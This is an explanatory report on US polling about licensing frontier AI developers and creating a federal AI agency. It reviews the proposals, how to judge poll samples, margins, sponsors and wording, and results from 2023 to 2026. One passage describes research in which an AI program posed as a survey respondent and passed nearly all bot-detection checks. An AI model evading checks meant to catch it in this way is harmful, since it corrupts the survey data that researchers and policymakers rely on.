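# Public polling on licensing frontier AI developers and creating a federal AI agency

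## What an AI license and an AI agency would do, and who has proposed them

Since 2023 American politicians, AI companies and advocacy groups have argued over two ideas for governing the most advanced artificial intelligence. One is to require a government license for companies that build the most capable systems. The other is to create a new federal agency for AI. Pollsters have asked the public about both ideas, usually in a sentence or two that leaves out a lot of detail.

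Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their makers are called frontier developers. A license is government permission that a developer must hold before training or releasing a model, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. Training means building a model by running huge amounts of data through computers, and release means letting outsiders use it. Pre-release approval is narrower. It requires a public body to clear a particular model before release, whether or not its developer holds a license. A dedicated agency is a new federal body that deals only with AI.

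An existing department could issue AI licenses, and Congress could create an AI agency without giving it the power to license. Someone who favors one of these proposals may therefore support or oppose the other.

### What the government could refuse

The proposals range from very light to very heavy control, and they are easiest to tell apart by what each would let officials refuse.

| Form of control | What the developer must do | What the government can refuse |
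|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may offer a model for examination | Nothing |
| Required testing | Submit the model to a government or outside tester | Nothing because of a bad result, though it can punish a developer that skips the test |
| Power to block | Nothing in advance | One release, if officials step in and make their case |
| Pre-release approval | Wait until a public body clears the model | Any model that has not passed |
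| License to release | Hold permission and keep to its conditions | The developer's right to release frontier models at all |
| License to train | Hold permission before training starts | The training itself, before the model exists |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, already tests advanced models, though no law requires companies to take part. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with CAISI voluntarily.

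Required testing can leave the release decision with the company. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the bill would require developers to submit advanced systems for tests of weaponization and loss of control before deployment, with penalties for non-compliance. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes evaluations that end in feedback to the developer and material for later rules. Despite the word "approval" in the headline, these fall short of a veto over a model that does badly.

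Under a power to block, unlike pre-release approval, a model can be released if officials do nothing. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked for a blocking power in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that its framework combined mandatory independent testing with legal authority for the government to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved), and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

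Supporters of pre-release approval for AI usually compare it to how the United States treats new drugs. One of the clearer descriptions is in the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a University of Maryland questionnaire that briefs people at length before they decide. Under the proposal it describes, a new AI program would have to pass tests run by the government or a government-verified third party, and a program that failed "would not be approved for general use." The proposal covers programs that make decisions about matters such as loans, hiring and insurance claims, not frontier models as such, but the same mechanism could also apply to frontier models.

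Under a licensing system, the government judges the company as well as the product. A developer that loses its license can't release any covered model, even a harmless one. If the license is required only for release, a company without one can still build a model and use it in-house, which a licensing requirement for training would prevent. Most licensing proposals also include milder controls as conditions, so people asked about "licensing" may picture anything from a registration form to a ban on unapproved training.

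### Who would do the refusing

Some agency has to run the tests and issue the licenses, and the simplest choice is to give an existing one more power. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would use the Energy Department, while other proposals would use CAISI, which is not yet established by statute. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would write CAISI into law with $300 million over three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director, which would keep the office well within the president's chain of command.

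A dedicated agency would be a new body with its own staff and budget. The Maryland questionnaire lists four jobs for it, which do not include licensing: monitoring AI and anticipating problems, defining best practices, recommending regulations to Congress and the executive branch, and enforcing the regulations they adopt.

The remaining option is a commission, such as the Federal Communications Commission, in which several members share the decisions that a single head would otherwise make. A commission could be a dedicated AI agency, but the best-known bill of this type would create one with a much broader remit.

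### Three proposals from 2023

Debate in Congress picked up on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records his proposal for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Altman gave no figure for the scale. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Graham is a Republican and the rest are Democrats.

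Two days later Welch and Senator Michael Bennet, also a Democrat, reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, which they had first put forward in 2022. It would set up a five-member commission that could hold hearings, investigate, fine companies and write rules for digital platforms. Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) explains that the sponsors had amended the bill's definition of "algorithmic process" to include content that algorithms generate, which extended the commission's reach to AI providers. The bill was still mainly about Big Tech, and the summary from Senator Bennet's office (2024) does not list licensing among the commission's powers.

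The Maryland researchers based their agency question on Bennet's bill, and their footnotes quote its language on anticipating and limiting harm. But they changed the proposal a good deal. Bennet's commission would regulate platforms and write its own rules, while the agency in the questionnaire would regulate only AI and would recommend rules for others to adopt. The answers are therefore evidence of what people think of the agency the researchers described, and only loosely of what they think of Bennet's bill.

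Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act in September 2023. The first of its five short paragraphs, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), proposes a licensing regime under a new, independent oversight body. The regime would extend well beyond frontier models, covering companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To qualify, developers would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators referred both to licenses and to companies having to "register", and did not specify when the body could refuse or revoke a license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University,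 noted that the key elements of such a scheme still needed to be defined.

Both the senators and OpenAI have since asked for less. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill would require tests, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed a plan for third-party audits in September 2026. An audit requirement is much weaker than the revocable license Altman described in 2023.

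### Where policy stands in December 2026

Congress has not required frontier developers to get a license or created a dedicated AI agency. The measures that exist are mostly voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models for a security review, which they may decline. The National Security Agency leads the program, which examines what models can do in offensive cyber operations, according to LawAI, a legal research group. At the same time, senior officials were considering mandatory licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration.

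The government has some power to block a model even without a licensing law. On June 12 the administration used export controls, an odd tool for the purpose, to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. LawAI explains that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI, followed on September 29. It is a set of voluntary commitments between companies and the president and does not amount to a license. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

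The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. The duties grow with the size of the developer, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists them: model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The list does not include a license for developers, though the bill does provide for licensing the evaluators who check them. The June draft from which the bill was drawn gave oversight to CAISI rather than to a new agency.

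Anthropic's competing text became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would allow the government to block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. Those evaluators would register with Commerce but need no license.

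Hashim and other safety advocates called the October draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's clause overriding some state laws. The draft keeps the blocking power in Anthropic's June framework but makes it hard to use.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were still drafting a bill that month. People who spoke to Gold considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

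Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act would need to be reintroduced. House Democrats had been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Any bill they pass still needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

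### The arguments over licensing and a single agency

A license lets officials stop a careless developer before anyone is hurt, whereas courts and regulators mostly act afterward. Supporters think this matters because some harms from AI would be too large or too permanent to repair. They add that companies racing each other to market will skimp on testing unless someone can stop them. Supporters of a single agency argue that it is needed because one AI system can affect lending, medicine and the power grid all at once, while each existing regulator watches only its own field and some problems go unaddressed. They say the agency could also represent the United States in negotiations over global standards. In a 2024 letter to the Senate's majority leader, Senators Bennet and Welch and their colleagues wrote, "Piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed." *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch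 Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024), from Senator Bennet's office, lists the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Communications Commission among the precedents for a new agency.

Opponents answer that federal agencies already oversee every field in which people use AI, so a new one would be a large bureaucracy repeating their work. The Maryland questionnaire has respondents rate each of its opposing arguments, which come from the Federalist Society, the Cato Institute and the Center for Data Innovation. One is that the country has never had an agency for a single type of technology, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission seems to be one. The worry about regulatory capture is more serious. Companies that want to bend the rules would need to win over only one agency, while today they would have to win over many. Licensing adds to this risk because firms that already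 hold licenses have good reason to want them to be hard to get. Blumenthal and Hawley evidently saw the problem and included conflict-of-interest rules, but such rules govern the agency's staff and do little about lobbying. Opponents also object that approval takes time and costs money, some of which customers end up paying, and that an agency that exists only to regulate AI may regulate too much of it and delay useful products.

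## Checking a poll: who was asked, who paid and what answers were offered

Few Americans have had reason to form a view on licensing AI developers, so their answers depend a good deal on how a pollster recruits them and on the questions and answer choices they are given. The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) survey of June 10 and 11, 2026 is a good test case. AIPI favors safety rules for advanced AI, but it published the full wording of its questions, so anyone can check its claims.

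### Who answered

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 people through opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint Exchange. People sign up for these panels to take surveys, usually for a small reward. Nobody can volunteer for a probability panel, which is also online, because the pollster picks people at random from the population and invites them to join. The University of Pennsylvania used a probability panel for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), two firms interviewed 1,002 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. Random selection is slow and expensive, and the most detailed polling on AI rules comes from opt-in panels.

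Pollsters also differ over whom to count. A survey of adults includes people who can't vote or never do. Registered voters are a narrower group, and likely voters are those the pollster expects to vote, which is partly a guess. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 95% of the likely voters sampled said they had voted in 2024. Among the registered voters in the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for TechNet, a network of technology executives, 11% had not voted in 2024.

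Polls of likely voters are most useful for predicting what Congress will do, while polls of adults are better for judging what the country wants. Comparing results from different groups can create a false trend. For example, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed registered voters about AI in 2024 and adults in 2026, so its results could differ even if nobody changed their mind.

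### What the margin of error covers

If a pollster picked n people purely at random, the 95% margin of error for a result near 50% would be:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), or 0.98 ÷ √n

Based on sample size alone, AIPI's poll of 1,007 people would have a margin of error of ±3.1 points. AIPI reports ±4.2 because it weighted the answers. It counted some people more than others to match its targets for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and it counted people less if they failed attention checks. Weighting makes a sample look more like the electorate, but it also increases random error because the result depends more on fewer people.

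The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so dividing the reported margin by the margin for a simple random sample of the same size, then squaring the result, gives the design effect. For AIPI that is (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85, so its 1,007 interviews are about as informative as 544 from a simple random sample. Subgroups have larger margins. AIPI interviewed about 339 Republicans, and if the same design effect applies to them, their margin is about ±7 points.

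The same calculation works for other polls. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) gives a margin of ±2.9 points for a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, where simple random sampling would give ±2.0. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) has a smaller margin than AIPI's poll, though it comes from almost the same week and has almost the same number of respondents. The table adds a YouGov poll for CBS News (2026) and an online poll by Scott Rasmussen for the Napolitan News Service (2026).

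| Poll | Respondents | Margin if simple random | Reported margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 |
| Puck, June 2026 | 1,012 likely voters | ±3.1 | ±3.7 | 1.4 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | 1.67 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 adults | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | 1.6 |
| Maryland, February 2026 | 2,509 adults | ±2.0 | ±2.9 | 2.2 |
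| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | ±2.2 | ±2 | None |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | None |

Annenberg states its design effect, and the figure matches the arithmetic. The last two polls appear more precise than they are. TechNet's pollster weighted its data but evidently left the effect of weighting out of the margin of error. Morning Consult at least labels the figure in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) an "unweighted margin of error." AIPI's margin is larger partly because its accounting is more honest.

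The Maryland figure is odd because the largest weight in the February survey was 2.5, and weights that small would rarely double the variance. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) also gives ±2.9 for a March survey of only 1,200 adults, which implies almost no design effect. The program may have put some of the February questions to only part of the sample, so 2.2 may reflect more than weighting.

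### What the margin leaves out

None of these margins allows for the possibility that people who join survey panels think differently from people who don't. The Pew Research Center (2023) measured the problem by comparing three probability panels and three opt-in samples with 28 benchmarks, such as government statistics. The probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in errors were especially large for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults.

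With an error of six points, 78% would still be a majority, but an error that size could easily create or hide a difference between groups. For instance, AIPI reports that 50% of voters under 35 prefer required government review of advanced models to voluntary review, against 65% of all voters. Young people are among the groups that opt-in panels measure worst, so that gap needs confirmation from a probability sample. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes a serious failure of this kind, in which an opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist* seemed to find that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust. When Pew surveyed its probability panel, very few did.

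In 2023 AIPI paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with the same wording, and the two sets of results were close. That is some reassurance, but YouGov also builds its samples from an opt-in panel, so both surveys could have been wrong in the same direction.

Online panels might also attract too many people who are comfortable with technology, so their results would, if anything, slightly understate the demand for AI regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month.

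A newer worry is that some respondents may not be people. Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch it, including logic puzzles. Attention checks like AIPI's would probably not stop such a program. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and lumps together different risks, though one of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants. A program's ability to pass the checks also doesn't show that many such programs take AI policy polls.

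### Who paid

Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which result to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) tends to ask about safeguards against catastrophic risks, and it promotes the results under titles such as *New Polling*, which announces that battleground voters want "AI guardrails."

The Maryland program takes no position on AI policy, but it wants to show that Democrats and Republicans agree more than Congress does. For its 2026 surveys, it chose questions that had won support from both parties in its earlier work. In October it announced that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally, but that agreement was partly a result of how it selected the questions. The individual percentages are still useful, but the count of policies is weak evidence of how often the parties agree in general.

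University and media pollsters usually have less at stake, but their wording isn't necessarily neutral. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a "bipartisan" government agency to regulate AI. If the question used that word, some of the 74% may have been approving of bipartisanship, which Congress can't guarantee in a real agency.

On the industry side, TechNet's November 2025 poll asked registered voters to choose between a single national AI policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies." The national policy won 71% to 29%. Respondents then answered a long series of questions, nearly all of which favored the national side. They heard that there had been more than 1,000 state AI bills that year, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country against foreign adversaries. Asked again, they chose the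 national policy 75% to 25%, a gain of only four points. TechNet led with the 75%, although the 71% is the better measure of what people thought before TechNet made its case.

AIPI's June 2026 poll may well have measured the same opinion as TechNet's, even though the results seem to conflict and the two sponsors have opposite aims. Only 16% of AIPI's likely voters said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and AIPI called overriding state laws the weakest proposal it had tested. But another 50% said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, and many of them presumably want the federal law to take over at that point. Together, the two groups make up 66% of respondents, or 77% of those with an opinion, which is very close to TechNet's result. TechNet never asked what should happen before a national policy exists, and AIPI's strictest option didn't mention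 a national policy to replace the state laws.

Both questions were defensible, but TechNet's summary is less so. TechNet reports in its key findings that 68% of voters think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The statement put to respondents was about *national* security standards, and it is much easier to agree that state and local authorities should not set those.

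Results that go against a sponsor's interests deserve extra weight. America's New Majority Project, a conservative effort tied to Newt Gingrich's firm Gingrich360, warned that limiting AI development might give China the lead. It still reported that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid development.

### What answers were on offer

Most questions about AI rules either ask whether respondents support or oppose a single proposal, or force them to choose between competing approaches. In a forced choice, the result depends as much on the alternative as on the proposal. In AIPI's survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Quoting the 63% alone would mislead people about how popular a ban is.

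AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ran from 59% to 78%.

| What respondents could choose | Format | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure | Arguments for both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% | 14% | No |
| Safety tests that a bill would require before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% | Yes |
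| A focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 69% | 19% | 12% | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | Forced choice | 68% | 20% | 12% | Yes |
| Required or voluntary review | Forced choice | 65% | 22% | 14% | No |
| A formal review process before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% | Yes |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Forced choice | 62% | 24% | 14% | Yes |
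| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% | Yes |

The question that produced the 78% did not include the counterargument to regulation, although AIPI's report claims that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached." It said mandatory standards would prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, and did not mention cost or slower innovation. The alternative was no regulation of AI systems at all, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. Few officials propose that. The 78% shows that people reject having no rules, but little about how strict they want the rules to be.

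Results ranged from 62% to 78% on the forced-choice questions and from 59% to 71% on the support-or-oppose questions, so format alone does not explain the range. A bill that would force AI companies to test their own models got 71% support, while testing by government experts under arrangements the government had worked out with the companies got 59%. The stronger measure was more popular even though both questions included similar complaints from critics about slower innovation and government power. People may have been warier of government officials doing the testing, but AIPI changed too many things between the two questions to be sure.

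AIPI calls these eight "framings," but they differ in substance as well as wording, so the 19-point range overstates the effect of wording alone. The same people probably answered all eight. AIPI mentions split-sample experiments, in which different respondents get different versions of a question, but its toplines show no reduced sample for any of the eight. Someone who has just endorsed one kind of safety review may endorse the next out of consistency. The survey is good evidence that a majority of likely voters want some federal oversight, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular form.

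Leaving out a "not sure" option can make a majority look larger. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. Among people who picked a side, the federal share was 78%. TechNet offered no such option when it asked about national and state policy. It did on most of its other questions, and often around a fifth of respondents chose it. The 71% and 75% it reported on national and state policy therefore include people who would have said they didn't know.

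Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, especially when the subject is unfamiliar. AIPI's highest figures, 82% to 86% agreement, come from three agree-or-disagree statements. One of them told respondents that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Someone who wanted Congress involved but doubted the risk had no way to say so. AIPI says it used no "advocacy-push items," which is hard to reconcile with that statement. TechNet also used many agree-or-disagree statements, and usually 60% to 71% of respondents agreed. A pollster could measure how much the tendency to agree raises these figures by giving half the sample the opposite statement, but neither AIPI nor TechNet reports doing so.

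### The Maryland policymaking simulation

The Maryland program tries to avoid snap answers by teaching people about a policy before asking for their decision. In February 2024, it did this with 3,610 registered voters from opt-in panels (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Respondents first read what AI is, what benefits people expect from it and what worries experts have, and that other experts find some of the worries exaggerated. Next they read about two ways the government can regulate, by stepping in after a product has harmed someone or by trying to prevent the harm. They then read a specific proposal and, in most cases, rated how convincing they found arguments for and against it. They also scored how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable." They gave their final recommendation only after the arguments. Experts on each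 side had reviewed the whole text beforehand, and the researchers checked that someone with a high school education could follow it.

This method deals with several faults of ordinary polls, because people know what they are judging and hear the best case against it. The ratings also show how convincing people find that opposing case. For government tests of AI programs that make important decisions, majorities found four of the five opposing arguments convincing, yet 81% recommended the tests. People often found both sides convincing, which might reflect the tendency to agree or might be a fair response to decent arguments.

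Critics of informed polling object that it measures the opinion of a public that doesn't exist, because real voters get no balanced briefing. If Congress took up AI licensing, voters would hear slogans and advertisements, with more coming from whichever side had more money. Defenders can reply that an ordinary poll measures something just as artificial, a reaction to a sentence that most people have never considered. The better method depends on the use. A senator who wants to know what constituents would favor after some thought should use an informed poll, but it won't show how they would react to an attack ad.

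A more practical complaint is that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result, even when experts review it. The Maryland text compared testing AI to the way the government tests new drugs, a familiar and fairly popular system. Before respondents reached the proposal for an AI agency, they had read at length about biased decisions, stolen data and fake videos, and had considered several other regulations. A briefing that opened with failed regulations might have produced different answers. Kull and colleagues report only the final recommendations, so readers can't tell how many respondents changed their minds during the survey.

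A rough comparison with the program's 2026 surveys suggests that the 2024 briefings didn't greatly change opinion. Published accounts of the 2026 surveys mention briefings and arguments only for the earlier work, so it is safest to treat the new results as answers to ordinary support-or-oppose questions. Support for government tests was 81% in 2024 and 78% in 2026, while support for an AI agency rose from 74% to 80%. If the briefings had pushed people strongly toward regulation, both figures should have been higher in 2024. Two years of news and a different population could hide a smaller effect.

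### How firm these opinions are

AI is not yet a priority for most voters. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. The sponsor, a new group launched by the AI safety advocate Alex Bores, would have hoped for a higher ranking.

The public also knows little about AI. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, 33% weren't sure, 36% said China and 12% said the United States. Seven months earlier, 48% of registered voters in TechNet's poll had said the United States was leading. Some of the difference arises because only Pew let people answer that the two countries were about equal. But answers would not vary this much between polls if people held firm beliefs.

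People who know little about AI still want it regulated. In Annenberg's summer survey, nearly half of those who had not used AI in the past month had heard little or nothing about it. These non-users were at least as likely as heavy users to say the government had done too little. Their share was higher, but there were only 253 of them, so the difference could be chance. *Proceed with Caution*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, similarly finds that familiarity with AI reduces fear but not the demand for regulation.

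In Annenberg's spring survey, 42% of people who don't use AI had no view on whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating it, compared with 28% of heavy users. It seems that people can want more regulation when they have barely followed the subject, but need some knowledge to prefer one institution over another. This is a reason to be more skeptical of polls about a particular agency than of polls about whether AI needs rules.

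Annenberg also provides the best evidence on whether people stick to their answers, because it interviewed 1,241 adults in both the spring and the summer of 2026. The correlation between their spring and summer answers, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers. Those figures are moderate, but even people's reports of how often they used AI correlated at only 0.66. Their attitudes were nearly as steady as their reported behavior, so they were not answering at random.

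Opinions on AI can still move quickly. Opposition to data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, while the share who thought the government had done too little barely changed, from 65% to 68%. The Fox News pollster Daron Shaw said in June that attitudes about AI regulation "remain fluid." Annenberg's total could have stayed steady even if people changed their minds, because switches in opposite directions would cancel out, and the center published no correlation for its regulation question. The center did not ask about licenses or a new agency in either survey.

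## Support for licenses and government approval of advanced models

Pollsters have almost never asked Americans about licenses for AI developers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), an inventory updated until January 2024, lists 45 surveys and gives the main results of most of them. Licenses come up in two of the 45. Later surveys have added little. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, apparently from May 2024, has 13 questions, none of which mention licenses, and the institute's surveys from January 2025 and June 2026 don't mention them either.

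The only two polls that mention a license are from 2023, and neither has a question about licensing alone. Pollsters don't seem to have asked Americans whether the government should license the training of a frontier model, even though senior officials were considering mandatory licensing in June 2026. Reports that the public supports licensing are probably based on one of the two 2023 questions or on a question about something else.

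### Two questions from 2023

In April 2023, three weeks before Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, Ipsos (2023) asked 1,120 adults about ten things the government could do about AI, including "Requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certifications." Of those surveyed, 74% supported this proposal (39% strongly and 35% somewhat), 12% opposed it, and 14% didn't know. The only proposals with more support were telling people when they are dealing with an AI system (81%) and making companies disclose how their systems work (77%).

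This 74% is the best polling evidence that supporters of licensing have, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Private bodies can issue certifications, so someone could support the item without wanting the government to approve anything. Because "developer" usually means a person who writes software, some respondents may have pictured a professional license like an electrician's. The wording also covered every kind of AI, from frontier models to a student's chatbot.

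Another answer from the same survey suggests that many supporters of licenses or certifications had in mind something milder than a power to shut companies out of the market, which most people would consider a major role for government. According to AI Impacts, 38% of respondents wanted the government to play a major role in overseeing AI, 49% wanted a minor role and 13% wanted none. Even if everyone in the 38% supported licenses or certifications, at least 36% of the sample supported them while wanting a minor government role or none.

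Respondents didn't agree with every proposal, however, and split 40% to 41% on tax breaks for companies that use AI responsibly. Ipsos drew its sample from opt-in panels and people recruited while browsing the web. It puts the uncertainty at ±5.1 points after weighting, which is too small to cast doubt on a 74% majority.

In the other poll, three months later, YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*. A policy that included licensing was supported by 64% and opposed by 13%, but the question combined licensing with two other measures.

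### Taking a bundled question apart

AI Impacts reproduces the proposal almost word for word. The proposal is that "any organization producing advanced AI models must require a license," all advanced models must go through a safety evaluation, and independent experts must audit all models. Respondents read brief arguments and gave one answer to the whole proposal.

AIPI found 64% support for a package that included a license and a safety evaluation, but support for the license alone could be higher or lower, depending on how people judge packages. If voters reject any package with a part they dislike, everyone in the 64% accepts the license, so support for it alone must be at least 64%. If they instead go by the part they care about most, and for nearly everyone that is the safety evaluation, support for the license alone could be 30% and the package would still get 64%. The poll result is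 consistent with either possibility.

In the same survey, AIPI also asked whether advanced models should have to "demonstrate safety" before release, with no license or audit required, and 65% said yes and 11% said no. These results are practically the same as those for the package that included licenses and audits. Voters may like licenses and audits as much as they like safety requirements, or they may have heard "safety" both times and paid little attention to the rest. The second explanation seems more likely, because hardly anyone reacted to an obvious oddity in the package. The evaluations would apply to "advanced" models, but the audits would apply to *all* models, which on a literal reading includes hobby projects.

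The poll still shows that a popular safety package stayed popular when a license was added. If the public had hated the idea, the gap between the two questions would have been larger. But the poll is poor evidence that voters would choose a license over compulsory testing, or that they would want officials to turn down a particular company. It also doesn't specify whether "producing" a model means training it or selling it. That difference was relevant at the time because the plan that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published seven weeks later would have restricted work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).

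AIPI fairly reported the package whole, but shortening the result to "64% support licensing" would be misleading. The Ipsos item has already been shortened in this way. *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*, by Voice of the People, a group that wants Congress to consult the public more, states that bipartisan majorities "support a licensing process for AI developers." Its listed evidence is the 74% support for "licenses or certification," so the summary omits certification. The entry also gives no figures by party.

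A pollster could easily avoid bundling the measures by asking about each one separately. Better still, the pollster could show each respondent a package of randomly chosen measures, so that some packages include a license and others don't. The difference in support between packages with and without a license would show how much the license raises or lowers it.

### Permission to build a model

Poll questions about a ban that lifts when some condition is met come closest to asking about permission to train. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 1,004 likely voters about such a ban. The statement in its *AI Principles* (2026) would ban work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Of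 those polled, 69% agreed with the statement, 9% disagreed and 24% weren't sure.

Before this item, respondents had chosen between six pairs of statements, most of which set human control and accountability against an industry that wanted to move fast. The item appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge." This context favors a ban, so the 69% is probably somewhat high. Even so, almost a quarter of respondents had no view, which is a lot for a statement that invites agreement.

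AIPI found higher support for a simpler condition in June 2026, when 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them" and 8% disagreed. The statement leaves open who would judge the demonstration, so a company might think it had met the condition once it had convinced itself.

Both statements are about building AI, so they come closer to a license to train than any question about release does. But a license, unlike a ban, would let one company go ahead while another had to wait. The statements also concern AI beyond human ability, while a license to train would have to cover the next frontier model whatever its abilities, because officials would decide before it existed.

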